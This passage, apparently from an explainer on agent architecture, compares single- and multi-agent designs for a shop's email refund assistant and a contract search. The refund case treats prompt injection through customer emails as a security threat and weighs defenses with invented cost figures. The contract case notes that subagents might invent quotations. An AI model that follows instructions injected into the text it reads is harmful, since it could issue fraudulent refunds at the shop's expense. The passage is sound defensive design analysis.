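The published advice conflicts on security. Emails from strangers and a payment tool arguably belong on opposite sides of a security boundary, so under Microsoft's decision tree the shop would go straight to several agents. Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's advice it would use one, because none of Anthropic's three situations or OpenAI's reasons to split applies.

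Microsoft is right to treat permissions as a separate criterion, but a single agent may still be enough. If the agent that reads the email fills in a typed form, and code calculates and pays the refund, the shop has separated the stranger's text from the payment without a second agent. A second agent becomes useful only if a later step needs judgment, such as choosing between a repair and a replacement. That agent should receive the form, not the email.

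### When reliability and security point in opposite directions

Letting the refund agent read the whole email makes it more reliable but also exposes it to injected instructions. The table compares three designs for the shop, using invented numbers. A wrong refund costs $30, and an employee's decision costs $4. Each injection attempt has a 3% chance of success, and a successful one costs the shop up to $5,000 with the broad refund tool or up to $140 with the other two designs. We assume the form causes more mistakes and more referrals to employees, because some emails don't fit it.

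| Per 1,000 emails | One agent, broad tool | One agent, narrow tool | Reader with a typed form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds | 10 ($300) | 10 ($300) | 20 ($600) |
| Cases for an employee | 0 | 10 ($40) | 50 ($200) |
| Average loss per injection attempt | $150 | $4.20 | $4.20 |
| Total with 1 attempt | $450 | $344 | $804 |
| Total with 10 attempts | $1,800 | $382 | $842 |

If the shop compared only the broad tool and the form, the choice would depend on how many attacks it expected, and the two options would break even at between three and four attacks per 1,000 emails. The expected attack rate is a poor basis for the decision, because attackers will send more emails once they find that one works.

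It is safer to set the largest loss the shop could accept from a successful attack, discard every design that could lose more, and choose the most reliable of the rest. In this example, a limit of $140 rules out the broad tool, and the single agent with the narrow tool is the most reliable design left. Reliability and security seemed to conflict because the refund tool could do more than the shop needed.

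Some conflicts would remain if the assistant also had to write free-form emails to suppliers. The shop could have a person approve the emails, or accept more mistakes from a second agent that never sees customers' text. If employees approve emails too carelessly and the second agent makes too many mistakes, the shop shouldn't use the assistant for these emails, since adding an agent that doesn't meet the limit would only make the system more complicated.

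### A broad document search

Suppose a company wants to find every supplier contract that allows a price increase next year. It has 6,000 contracts, averaging 5,000 tokens each, in three national archives. A single agent would have to work through these 30 million tokens in batches and keep only summaries. Each archive can be searched without the others, the agents only need to read, and each result is short.

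This case meets the conditions for parallel work and for separate contexts. In Anthropic's internal test of similar work, a research system led by Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2%, but used far more tokens. The weak web-research results from Kim and colleagues are a reason to run a pilot before committing to the design.

In the pilot, lawyers could mark the right answers in 200 contracts. The company would then measure missed contracts, false positives, cost and time for a single agent using compaction, the same agent with a larger budget, and an orchestrator with one subagent per archive. It should also test a plain program that sends each contract to a model with the same question. If the program does as well as the agents, the task doesn't need agents. Agents are more useful when one document shows which other document to read,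 for example when a contract refers to an amendment stored elsewhere.

How much the extra searching is worth depends on what a missed contract would cost. If a single agent's search costs $50, the multi-agent version would cost $150 to $500, using Anthropic's estimate of 3 to 10 times as much. That would be worth paying if one missed contract could cost the company thousands of dollars, but not if someone only wants a few examples for a meeting.

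If the company does use several agents, it should divide them by archive, so that each keeps the context for its own contracts. Separate agents for searching, reading and summarizing would add handoffs within every archive. One agent should write the final list, in line with Yan's advice. The subagents need only read access, and each can return a contract number with the exact clause, so that a program can catch invented quotations by checking that the clause appears in the contract. A lawyer would still have to check that the clause permits the increase.
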